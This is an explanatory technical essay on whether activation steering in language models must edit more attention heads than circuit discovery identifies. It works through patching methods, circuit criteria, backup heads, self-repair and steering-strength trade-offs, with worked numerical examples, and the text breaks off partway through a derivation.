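# Whether steering must reach more attention heads than circuit discovery finds

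## Attention heads, circuits and steering

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that move information from one token position to another. Two lines of research intervene on these heads. Circuit discovery looks for a small set of heads and other components that accounts for a behaviour. Steering changes a behaviour without retraining, by editing the model's activations (the internal values it computes) while it runs.

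Some researchers infer that steering must reach more attention heads than circuit discovery finds, because other heads may duplicate the discovered ones or compensate for their loss. No single paper seems to have originated this claim, so it is best treated as an inference on which several kinds of experiment bear.

A chat model may go easy on a haiku when the user writes "I love this haiku" and find fault with the same haiku when the user writes "I hate this haiku". *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast as a test task. Suppose the model has 1,024 attention heads, and a researcher who wants frank criticism in both cases scores every head and finds ten that explain most of the difference. She could edit those ten, edit a different set on the theory that the best heads for explaining a behaviour are not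 the best for changing it, or edit all 1,024 and accept any other changes that result. Her choice depends on what the score measured and how an edit affects the rest of the model.

### What a head adds

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), whose *COMPASS* is a method for steering mathematical reasoning, write out the update that each layer makes. Without the layer numbers it is

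$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \mathrm{mlp} + \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, a^{h}$$

Here $a^{h}$ is the vector that head $h$ computes, often only 64 or 128 numbers long. The matrix $W_O^{h}$ projects it up to the full size of the stream, and $\mathrm{mlp}$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward block. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each contributes its own term, so an experimenter can change one term without changing the others in that layer. But later layers take their input from the stream, so the change can affect every head in those layers.

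Inside a head there are two separable computations. One fixes where the head attends: the head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can look back to, takes their dot products, and turns these into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The other fixes what the head copies. It multiplies the stream at each position by a matrix $W_V$ and takes the weighted sum,

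$$a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues call these the QK (query-key) and OV (output-value) parts. Editing a head's output changes neither part of that head. Editing the residual stream before the head can change where the head attends, what it copies, or both.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those into probabilities. Experimenters mostly track the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer they care about minus the logit of a rival. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most. Because the stream is a sum, the components' contributions to the logit difference are roughly additive, though a normalisation step keeps them from being exactly so. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that an intervention can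 make the logit difference look better merely by damaging the model, because the damage lowers the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

### Finding the heads

The oldest test is ablation, which replaces a head's output with an uninformative value to see how the model's behavior changes. Zero is the obvious choice, but a somewhat crude one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zeroing heads gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset. So they replaced each head's output with its average over matching sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head was carrying while preserving the information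 that it was carrying a name.

Activation patching is more targeted, since it swaps in the value the head would have had on a contrasting prompt. In the haiku case the researcher runs the model on the "hate" prompt and stores the output of head $h$. She then runs it on the "love" prompt, overwrites that head's output with the stored one, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and checks how far the reply has moved. The size of the move is the head's indirect effect:

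$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = m\big(x_{\text{orig}};\; a^{h} \leftarrow a^{h}(x_{\text{con}})\big) - m(x_{\text{orig}})$$

where $x_{\text{orig}}$ is the original prompt, $x_{\text{con}}$ the contrasting one, and $m$ a number read off the output. For one-token answers $m$ is usually the logit difference, as in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026). For whole replies, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use the log-probability of the contrasting reply minus the log-probability of the original reply. If $m$ is −4 before the patch and −1 after it, the head scores 3. (Their printed formula leaves out the unpatched term, which is the same for every head and so doesn't affect the ranking.) They average over 50 pairs of prompts and rank the heads.

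Such rankings can be very uneven. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched the heads of Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, on a task of matching items by relation. A few heads accounted for essentially all of the total effect, and most had a negligible effect. Zeroing the three strongest heads reduced the model's performance to chance when it had to answer without first reasoning in text. Results like this make editing only ten heads look attractive.

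Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in different directions answers different questions. Copying a head's activations from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the head is necessary to keep it. If a behaviour needs heads A and B together, A looks useless in the first test, because restoring it alone does nothing while B is still wrong, but essential in the second, because corrupting it alone destroys the behaviour.

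A head's patching score also depends on the state in which the prompt leaves every other head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that patching estimates the effect that runs through the head plus an interaction term, which measures how much that effect changes with the states of other components. The interaction is negligible when the model behaves almost linearly between the original and patched-in activations, and it grows as they move apart. A large interaction can make an important head look inert or a minor one look important.

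Patching also costs a forward pass for every head on every prompt. Attribution patching avoids this by pretending the model is linear near the original activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(h) = \nabla_{a^{h}} m(x_{\text{orig}}) \cdot \big(a^{h}(x_{\text{con}}) - a^{h}(x_{\text{orig}})\big)$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the head's vector, and the dot product multiplies each sensitivity by how much that number would change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) computes the scores for all components at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It scores every edge (a connection between two components), sorts the edges by score and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit.

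The approximation can be poor. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with real patching on fourteen pairings of a model with a task. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ran from about 7% to about 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and an extra backward pass per component removes a good part of it in most settings. On the Mary-and-John task, one GPT-2 head ranked seventh by real patching but twenty-seventh by the estimate, so a cutoff at twenty heads would have dropped it. A circuit can therefore be missing heads because the estimate is wrong, which is a separate problem from heads standing in for each other.

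### What makes a set of heads a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and their connections that is meant to account for the model's behaviour on a task. To run a circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues ablate everything outside it. Here $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit and $F$ is average performance, measured by the mean logit difference. They require a circuit to meet three criteria.

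A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.

Completeness asks that the circuit and the model also stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Imagine a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who reports only one of them has a faithful circuit. Delete that sub-circuit from both sides, though, and the reported circuit is empty while the model carries on as before, so the report was incomplete. The trouble with completeness is the phrase "every subset". A circuit of 26 heads, the number Wang and colleagues found, has some 67 million subsets, and they could only sample them.

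Minimality asks that every component $v$ in the circuit should earn its place. There has to be some set $K$ of other circuit components such that, once $K$ is gone, losing $v$ as well makes a real difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

This favours small sets because it excludes heads that never make a difference, but as written it is fairly lenient. In the two-sub-circuit model, both sub-circuits pass because each matters once the other is missing. Common usage is stricter. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of circuit discovery as extracting a "minimally sufficient subnetwork", which makes one of the two sub-circuits surplus. Ranking methods also tend to be stricter, because they score each component with the others intact and keep only those above a cutoff. They therefore exclude a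 head that changes little when patched alone, even if it might matter in other circumstances.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging circuits by the trade-off between size and performance. They would be more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10%, which is a sensible preference when the goal is explanation. They add that researchers typically test only whether the circuit they found is sufficient and don't claim it is the smallest. The ten heads in the haiku case were therefore sufficient on one measure, at a cutoff the researcher chose, and the other 1,014 may also contribute.

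### Steering

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks steering into three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add that vector to the activations during generation. The vector usually comes from a contrast. Early work subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on another ("Love" minus "Hate"), and later work averaged over many examples to get something more robust. The standard recipe for a head is the difference in means,

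$$v^{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{h}\big(x^{\text{con}}_i\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{h}\big(x^{\text{orig}}_i\big),$$

which in the haiku case is the head's average output on "hate" prompts minus its average output on "love" prompts. To steer a chosen set of heads $S$, the researcher makes the replacement

$$a^{h} \leftarrow a^{h} + \alpha\, v^{h} \quad \text{for each } h \in S .$$

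The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and the width is the number of heads in $S$, or their share of all heads. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes steering in the residual stream in the same form, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is computed from the stream at some layer. A researcher can also steer by rescaling a head's own output, $a^h \leftarrow \alpha\, a^h$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ ablates the head, and Zhang and colleagues remark that the operation is identical in discovery and steering, with only the purpose differing.

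Since $W_O$ is linear, steering the heads of one layer adds a single fixed vector to the residual stream, namely

$$\alpha \sum_{h \in S} W_O^{h}\, v^{h} .$$

So within one layer, head steering is a kind of residual-stream steering in which the researcher chooses which heads contribute to the vector. If $S$ is every head in the layer, the sum is the difference in means of the layer's whole attention output. A vector computed from the residual stream also includes what the earlier layers and feed-forward blocks added to it.

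The same sum shows that going from ten heads to a hundred at a fixed $\alpha$ usually makes the total push larger as well as broader, unless the added vectors cancel. An experiment that varies only the number of heads therefore can't separate the effects of width and strength. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues searched over both, testing 1% to 10%, 50% and 100% of heads, each at strengths from 1 to 10.

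Values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable between papers either. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues multiply the raw difference in means by $\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 1 shifts a head's output by the average gap between the two kinds of prompt. Dutta and colleagues shrink the difference to unit length and scale it by the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. Their $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations, so the same value is comparable across heads whose outputs differ in size.

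Steering can also require changes in activation far larger than those the model produces by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, though in only two settings, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in activation between the source and target cases, and steering at the natural size did almost nothing. Activation patching scores a head at exactly the natural size, and attribution patching extrapolates from an infinitesimal change, so a high rank from either method may not predict how the head will respond to a change dozens of times larger.

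Success is easy to measure when answers are right or wrong, as with the mathematics problems on which Dutta and colleagues report accuracy. Open-ended replies need a judge, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, grade whether each steered reply expressed the intended concept, stayed on the topic of the request, and was fluent. The concept grade measures success, and the other two detect the most common side effects, since a model steered too strongly tends to ramble or become incoherent. For the haiku task, the concept question was whether the steered reply pointed out more flaws than the unsteered one, so a steered model that found fault with everything, deserved or not, would pass.

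## The argument from redundancy, worked through in a small model

The researcher with ten high-scoring heads might expect that editing those ten would be enough to change how the model judges a haiku. The argument that it won't be enough goes like this:

1. Circuit discovery mostly scores heads one at a time, with the rest of the model intact, and keeps those that score above a cutoff.
2. Some behaviours have redundant heads. Either several heads carry the same signal at once, or one head supplies the signal when another stops.
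3. A redundant head changes little when a researcher removes it alone, so it scores low and discovery leaves it out.
4. If a steering edit reaches only the discovered heads, the heads left out will maintain or restore the original behaviour.
5. So steering has to reach more heads than circuit discovery finds.

Step 4 is the weak step. Removal experiments can show that some heads compensate for a missing head. But a steering edit usually adds something to a head's output, and other heads may not respond to an addition as they would to a removal.

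Mueller (2024) comes closest to an early statement of the argument. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller argues that intervening on one component at a time misses redundant causes, then asks whether this partly explains why the most causally important components are not the best places to edit a model. Mueller is asking about edits to a model's weights and doesn't test the explanation.

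Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, apply something close to step 4 to layers. They add vectors to the residual stream at several layers, which they say keeps later layers from compensating for the earlier pushes. But they warn that these pushes can compound and make the text less fluent. Compensation makes a push smaller than intended and compounding makes it larger, so step 4 needs evidence about which happens. Their ablation tests vary which features go into the vectors and how well the vectors line up across layers, so they don't isolate compensation.

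### What "broader" could mean

The claim that steering must be broader than a circuit has at least three readings, and evidence for one can count against another.

On one reading, steering must reach the circuit plus its backups, so the researcher keeps her ten heads and adds the ones that take over when those ten change. The premises support this reading most directly. If it is correct, adding the backups will help a lot and adding other heads will help little.

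The best heads to steer might overlap only partly with the circuit, and they might not outnumber the heads in it. A circuit includes heads that do intermediate work, such as moving information between tokens. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, suggests that editing these heads may make steering unstable. If so, she should drop some of her ten heads.

She steers all the heads, or the whole residual stream, so she doesn't need to know which heads are backups. A vector added to the residual stream reaches every head in the later layers, including heads that have nothing to do with haiku.

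Published results support different readings. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered well with a sparse set of heads, while *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) got its best results with about 38% of heads. In vision-language models, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) found that random sets of heads steered about as well as discovered ones at the usual steering strength.

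Even if successful steering edits turn out larger than circuits, that wouldn't by itself show redundancy, because people who look for circuits have wanted small explanations, while people who steer have only needed edits that work. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, noted that steering methods therefore tended to intervene throughout a model. They tried to serve both aims with a method that learns one multiplier for each location, such as one layer's attention output at one token position. Training favors edits that switch the model between the right answer and the wrong one, leave other tokens' probabilities alone, and change few locations.

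On two simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, the multipliers worked about as well as learned steering vectors and changed much less. With one site per layer of GPT-2 XL and a 19-token prompt, the method requires learning 912 numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for the vectors. Stoehr and colleagues also point out that an edit can work without showing where the model computes the behaviour, since edits elsewhere might work equally well. So if the researcher succeeds by editing a hundred heads, that doesn't show that the circuit contains a hundred heads.

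### A primary head and its backup

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two heads each write a single number, and the total is how strongly the model leans towards praising the haiku. The primary head writes $p = 2$. The backup head reads the primary's output and writes

$$b = 0.9 \times \max(0,\; 2 - p),$$

so it stays silent while the primary writes 2 or more and makes up 90% of any shortfall.

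| Edit | Primary | Backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the primary | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Push the primary to −2 | −2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Push the primary to −2 and disable the backup | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Push the primary to 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the primary lowers the total by only 0.2, so a test that removes one head at a time would measure a tenth of the primary's contribution and none of the backup's. Pushing the primary further also has little effect, because the total is $1.8 + 0.1p$ when $p$ is below 2. Bringing the total to −2 through the primary alone would require pushing it to −38, and a real model would probably stop producing sensible text long before that.

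The backup responds only when the primary's output falls short, so it does not counteract an increase. This kind of redundancy therefore blocks suppression but not promotion, and step 4 is too general.

She may not need more heads even for suppression. She could leave the primary alone and add −4 to the backup's output, which also brings the total to −2. This works because the backup responds to the primary and nothing responds to the backup. The single edit has to be on the head that the removal test scored at zero, which fits the "different set" reading better than the "circuit plus backups" one. Rescaling the backup wouldn't work, since its output here is zero. If a third head later in the model responded to the total, it might undo this edit too.

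Now replace the backup with a counterweight, a head that writes against the primary. Say it writes $-0.5p$, which is −1 in the intact model. Measured from that normal level, its output is

$$-0.5 \times (p - 2).$$

Adding 2 to the primary moves the counterweight by −1, for a net gain of 1. Unlike the backup, the counterweight partly offsets changes to the primary in both directions. If she wanted a gain of 2, she could edit the counterweight as well, or she could add 4 to the primary. So when steering a circuit's heads has too little effect, the solution could be to steer them more strongly rather than to steer more heads. Researchers have measured both backups and counterweights in real models, so she can't assume she is dealing with one and not the other.

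### Does adding signal get around redundancy?

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give a general reason to doubt step 4. They studied the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions, and each direction with its current strength is a feature. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They suggest that other features carried the same information, or that the model recovered it from another token. They argue that steering "adds signal instead of removing one of several carriers", so redundancy doesn't stop it from working.

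That matches what happens when the primary goes up to 4. But the experiments behind it concern features, not heads, and used strong pushes of twice a feature's peak activation at every token position. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that this takes the model outside its normal range. They also used only one size of push, so they draw conclusions about an effect's direction and consistency, but not about how it grows with the strength of the push.

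Their control experiment shows how much a strong push can do regardless of its direction. They tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of these, respectively, had effects consistent enough to pass the test they used for real features. Most of these effects were incoherent, and none brought out the traits of the model's default assistant, whereas some real features did. So a large push into the residual stream can overcome redundancy, but this is only weak evidence about what a moderate push to ten heads would do.

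Adding a steering vector may suppress one behavior as well as promote another. The haiku vector is a difference between "hate" and "love" outputs, so adding it may increase criticism and reduce praise at the same time. If some heads restore missing praise, they will counteract that part of the edit.

Models sometimes recover from added signal. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B practical questions while steering it towards unrelated topics. In 3.8% of trials, the model broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it may have missed other recoveries.

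These corrections probably aren't much like the response of a backup head. A backup head responds within a single pass through the model, whereas the corrections came after the model had already written something off topic. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an off-topic opening without steering, it corrected itself more often (7% to 13.5% of the time, against 2% to 3% with steering), so the text seems to prompt most of the corrections. But the text doesn't explain everything, because the steered model did better after a natural correction than after an on-topic opening of the same length that the experimenters supplied. There may be some internal resistance to added signal, but it rarely overcame the steering in these tests.

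### Strength against width

Broader steering might be better even in a model with no redundancy, because many small pushes may do less damage than one large push. Let $a_h$ be the push on head $h$, $g_h$ the change in the wanted behaviour per unit of push, and $c_h$ a measure of how much that head's push harms everything else. Suppose that

$$\text{effect} = \sum_h g_h a_h, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_h c_h a_h^2 .$$

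If every $g$ and $c$ is 1, producing an effect of 4 through one head takes a push of 4, and the penalty, which is the push squared, is 16. Splitting the effect equally among four heads takes a push of 1 on each, for a total penalty of 4.

Now suppose that one of the four heads has $g = -1$, so that pushing it works against the goal, and that all four share one strength $a$. The effect is $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)a = 2a$, so reaching the target of 4 requires $a = 2$. The sum of the squared strengths is then $4 \times 2^2 = 16$, the same as for steering one good head alone. Dropping the bad head would lower the sum to about 5.3, and pushing it the other way would lower it to 4.

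Such heads occur in practice. Dutta and colleagues note that a head whose output indicates whether an answer is correct may have no effect on the answer, or the opposite of the intended effect. When they steered the heads that best indicated correctness, accuracy improved little or not at all, and sometimes fell. Their method instead selects heads by how much each one shifts the next-token logits.

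With a shared strength and every $c$ equal to 1, the cost of reaching an effect $E$ with $k$ heads is

$$\frac{E^2}{k\,\bar{g}^2},$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of $g$ over the heads in use. Going from one head to four pays only if the average stays above half of the first head's $g$. A researcher who works down a ranked list will usually see the average fall, so at some point more heads will make things worse. If she can set each head's strength separately, the lowest possible cost is $E^2 / \sum_h (g_h^2 / c_h)$, and an extra head can never raise it. In this model, then, weak heads do harm only because they have to share a strength with the good ones.

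In the backup example, the same formula shows how much the choice of head matters. If $g$ includes the responses of later heads, $g$ for downward pushes is 0.1 at the primary and 1 at the backup. With both $c$ values at 1, the penalty for lowering the total by 4 is 1,600 through the primary alone, 16 through the backup alone, and 15.8 with the best mix. Using the backup instead of the primary cuts the penalty a hundredfold, and adding the primary then cuts it by about another 1%.

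This argument assumes that effects are linear, that the harm from steering each head grows with the square of its push, and that these harms add up across heads. The first two assumptions have some support. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds that behave this way under certain conditions. As the steering vector gets longer, the lower bound on the wanted behaviour rises roughly linearly over a limited range. The upper bound on helpfulness, meaning the chance of a correct answer to an unrelated question, falls with the square of the vector's length when that length is near zero. The square comes from the assumption that the vector shifts the scores of unrelated answers at random, up as often as down, so the shifts mostly cancel to first order.

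*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows where this approximation stops working. The paper derives how a simplified model responds to steering and tests the predictions on eleven language models. The model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the steering strength only near zero, and levels off when the strength is large. The wanted concept mostly follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then hardly at all. A very large push therefore adds less error than the square would predict, but it is of little use for steering, because the normalisation step has by then made the output depend on the steering vector alone and not on the prompt.

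Both of these works vary the length of the steering vector and not the number of heads, so they don't support the assumption that the harms from each head add up independently, and most of the result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that the harm is the square of the length of the combined vector that the edits write into the residual stream. If four heads write in the same direction, four pushes of 1 make a vector of length 4, and the harm is 16, the same as for one head pushed by 4. If they write at right angles, the combined length is 2 and the harm is 4. Steering more heads helps when the wanted effects add up and the side effects point in different directions, and she would have to measure whether that is true of a given set of heads.

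### OR-type and AND-type dependence

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe how components combine. In its toy transformer, two heads feed a function that determines the output. With an OR gate, the output is 1 if either head is active, and with an AND gate, it is 1 only if both are. With an additive gate, the output is the sum of the heads' contributions, which are 1 and 1.5.

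| Dependence | Remove one head from the working model | Restore one head when both are off | Heads to disable to stop the behaviour | Heads to activate to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | No change | Full output | Both | Either |
| AND | Output lost | No change | Either | Both |
| Additive | Part of the output lost | Part of the output restored | Both | Both, for the full output |

Suppose a researcher removes one head at a time and adds up the losses. She gets 0 for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate, although the output was 1 in both cases. For the additive gate she gets 2.5, which is right. So tests on single components undercount OR-type heads and overcount AND-type heads. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) list this as a limitation of their search in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. They swapped activations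 one site at a time and found that 23 of the 64 heads in the language model ALBERT help it work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They would have preferred to test combinations of heads, but there were too many.

The table also shows which search suits each goal. To stop an OR-type behaviour, she needs every head that is sufficient alone, which she can find by restoring heads one at a time. To produce an AND-type behaviour, she needs every head that is individually necessary, which she can find by removing heads one at a time. According to Chen and colleagues, most circuit discovery works by removal. The argument from redundancy is therefore strongest for someone who searched by removal and wants to stop an OR-type behaviour.

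In that case she may be able to solve the problem with a better search. When Chen and colleagues tested removal-based searches on their OR gate, one that discards connections one by one kept only one of the two heads, depending on the order in which it tried them. Attribution patching found neither. They then combined removal with restoration and tested the combined search on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Deleting the resulting circuits damaged the model more than deleting circuits of the same size found by removal alone, which suggests that the combined search caught connections the other missed. For two of the three search methods, though, the new circuits were hardly more faithful, so a test of faithfulness alone wouldn't have shown the difference. Mueller also recommends searching in both directions, by injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

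How often this matters depends on how common OR-type dependence is. On the Mary-and-John task, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates joined components with different functions. But the additive gates contributed the most to the output, and those are easy to find by removal. Mueller also expected shared causes in neural networks to be mostly additive, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated a group of components in a large language model that were fully redundant while all of them were active.

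Backup heads are a different case, which Mueller calls preemption. In preemption, one cause prevents another from acting, as when one child's rock breaks a bottle just before a second child's rock would have. Backup heads are easier to look for, because a researcher can disable the heads she has already found and score the remaining ones again.

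## Removal experiments: heads that matter only after others are gone

The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 small, where they help complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Several later studies of backups use their circuit as a test case because it lists the backup heads.

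### The indirect object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. It prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, by an average logit difference of 3.56. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to the logits, so that no other head could react to the change. Once they had the heads that write the answer, they used the same method to find the heads that feed those ones. In the order the model runs them, the steps are:

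1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads write the same thing by a different route, with help from previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass this information on. It enters the queries of the name movers and turns their attention away from "John".
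3. Also at "to", the name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two of the three name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10 (counting from zero). To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors at name tokens through each head's OV matrix and read off the predictions. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

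Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same name and make the model less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the loss from confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers contribute little in the intact model but take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the name movers.

These three groups make up 13 of the circuit's 26 heads, so the published circuit already includes the backups, which a ranked list of single-head scores would probably omit. Whether steering must reach heads outside the circuit therefore depends partly on how thorough the search for it was.

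The backups make up for most of the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three name movers, and the margin between the two names fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise had kept the margin from falling further, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while freezing the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

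So deleting the name movers would mostly fail to stop GPT-2 small from answering "Mary". The argument from redundancy depends on something similar happening in other models, on other tasks, and with steering vectors instead of deletion.

### How much of a lost head comes back

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation on factual prompts when they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late feed-forward layers cancel part of what earlier layers write, and cancel less when the earlier output is missing.

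Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

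If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. It was usually partial, and for the same head the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

They think partial repair is a limited problem for circuit discovery. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so an important head will usually stay near the top of the ranking even if ablation understates its effect. But this argument doesn't apply to the heads that do the repairing, which can score close to zero in the intact model.

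Some of the repair doesn't come from heads at all. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the factor to $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

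Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 to it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, though they consider the figure rough. They describe it in one place as a share of a head's direct effect and in another as a share of self-repair. Either way, this part of self-repair is no reason to steer more heads, because the final rescaling multiplies all the logits by about the same positive factor. It can't restore the original answer once another token has a higher logit.

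Neurons in the feed-forward layers account for some of the remaining compensation. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In a smaller model, the neurons that did the most repair varied from prompt to prompt. Adding more heads to a steering edit would still leave these neurons unedited.

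Repair can even happen inside a single head, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe in the paper that introduced GIM, a correction to gradient-based scores. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so weight that leaves one token goes to the others. Suppose two tokens carry the same name and have attention scores of 4, while a third carries nothing useful and has a score of 0. Each name token gets 49.5% of the attention. If an experimenter blocks one of them, the other's share rises to 98.2%, and the head copies the name almost as strongly as before. Ablation then makes the components that produced the blocked score look unimportant. A steering vector added to the head's output enters after this step, so redistribution within that head can't cancel it.

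### Removing the primaries first

Gong and colleagues developed a method for finding backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary heads, such as the three name movers. The method then measures how much each other head $u$ matters with $S$ present and with $S$ removed, and ranks the heads by the increase. If $z$ stands for the model's logits and the subscript lists the ablated heads, the score is

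$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2 .$$

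This ignores shifts that raise every logit equally, which don't affect the model's predictions. It also doesn't require the researcher to say which answer is right.

The subtraction separates backup heads from heads that are always important. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, even if its effect is large. A dormant backup, like the one in the invented two-head model, goes from having no effect to having a large one, so its score is large.

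Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to ordinary scores. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent. Take two other heads, a backup with activation $a_b$ and an irrelevant head with activation $a_n$, both equal to 1 in the intact model. Suppose that the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w ,$$

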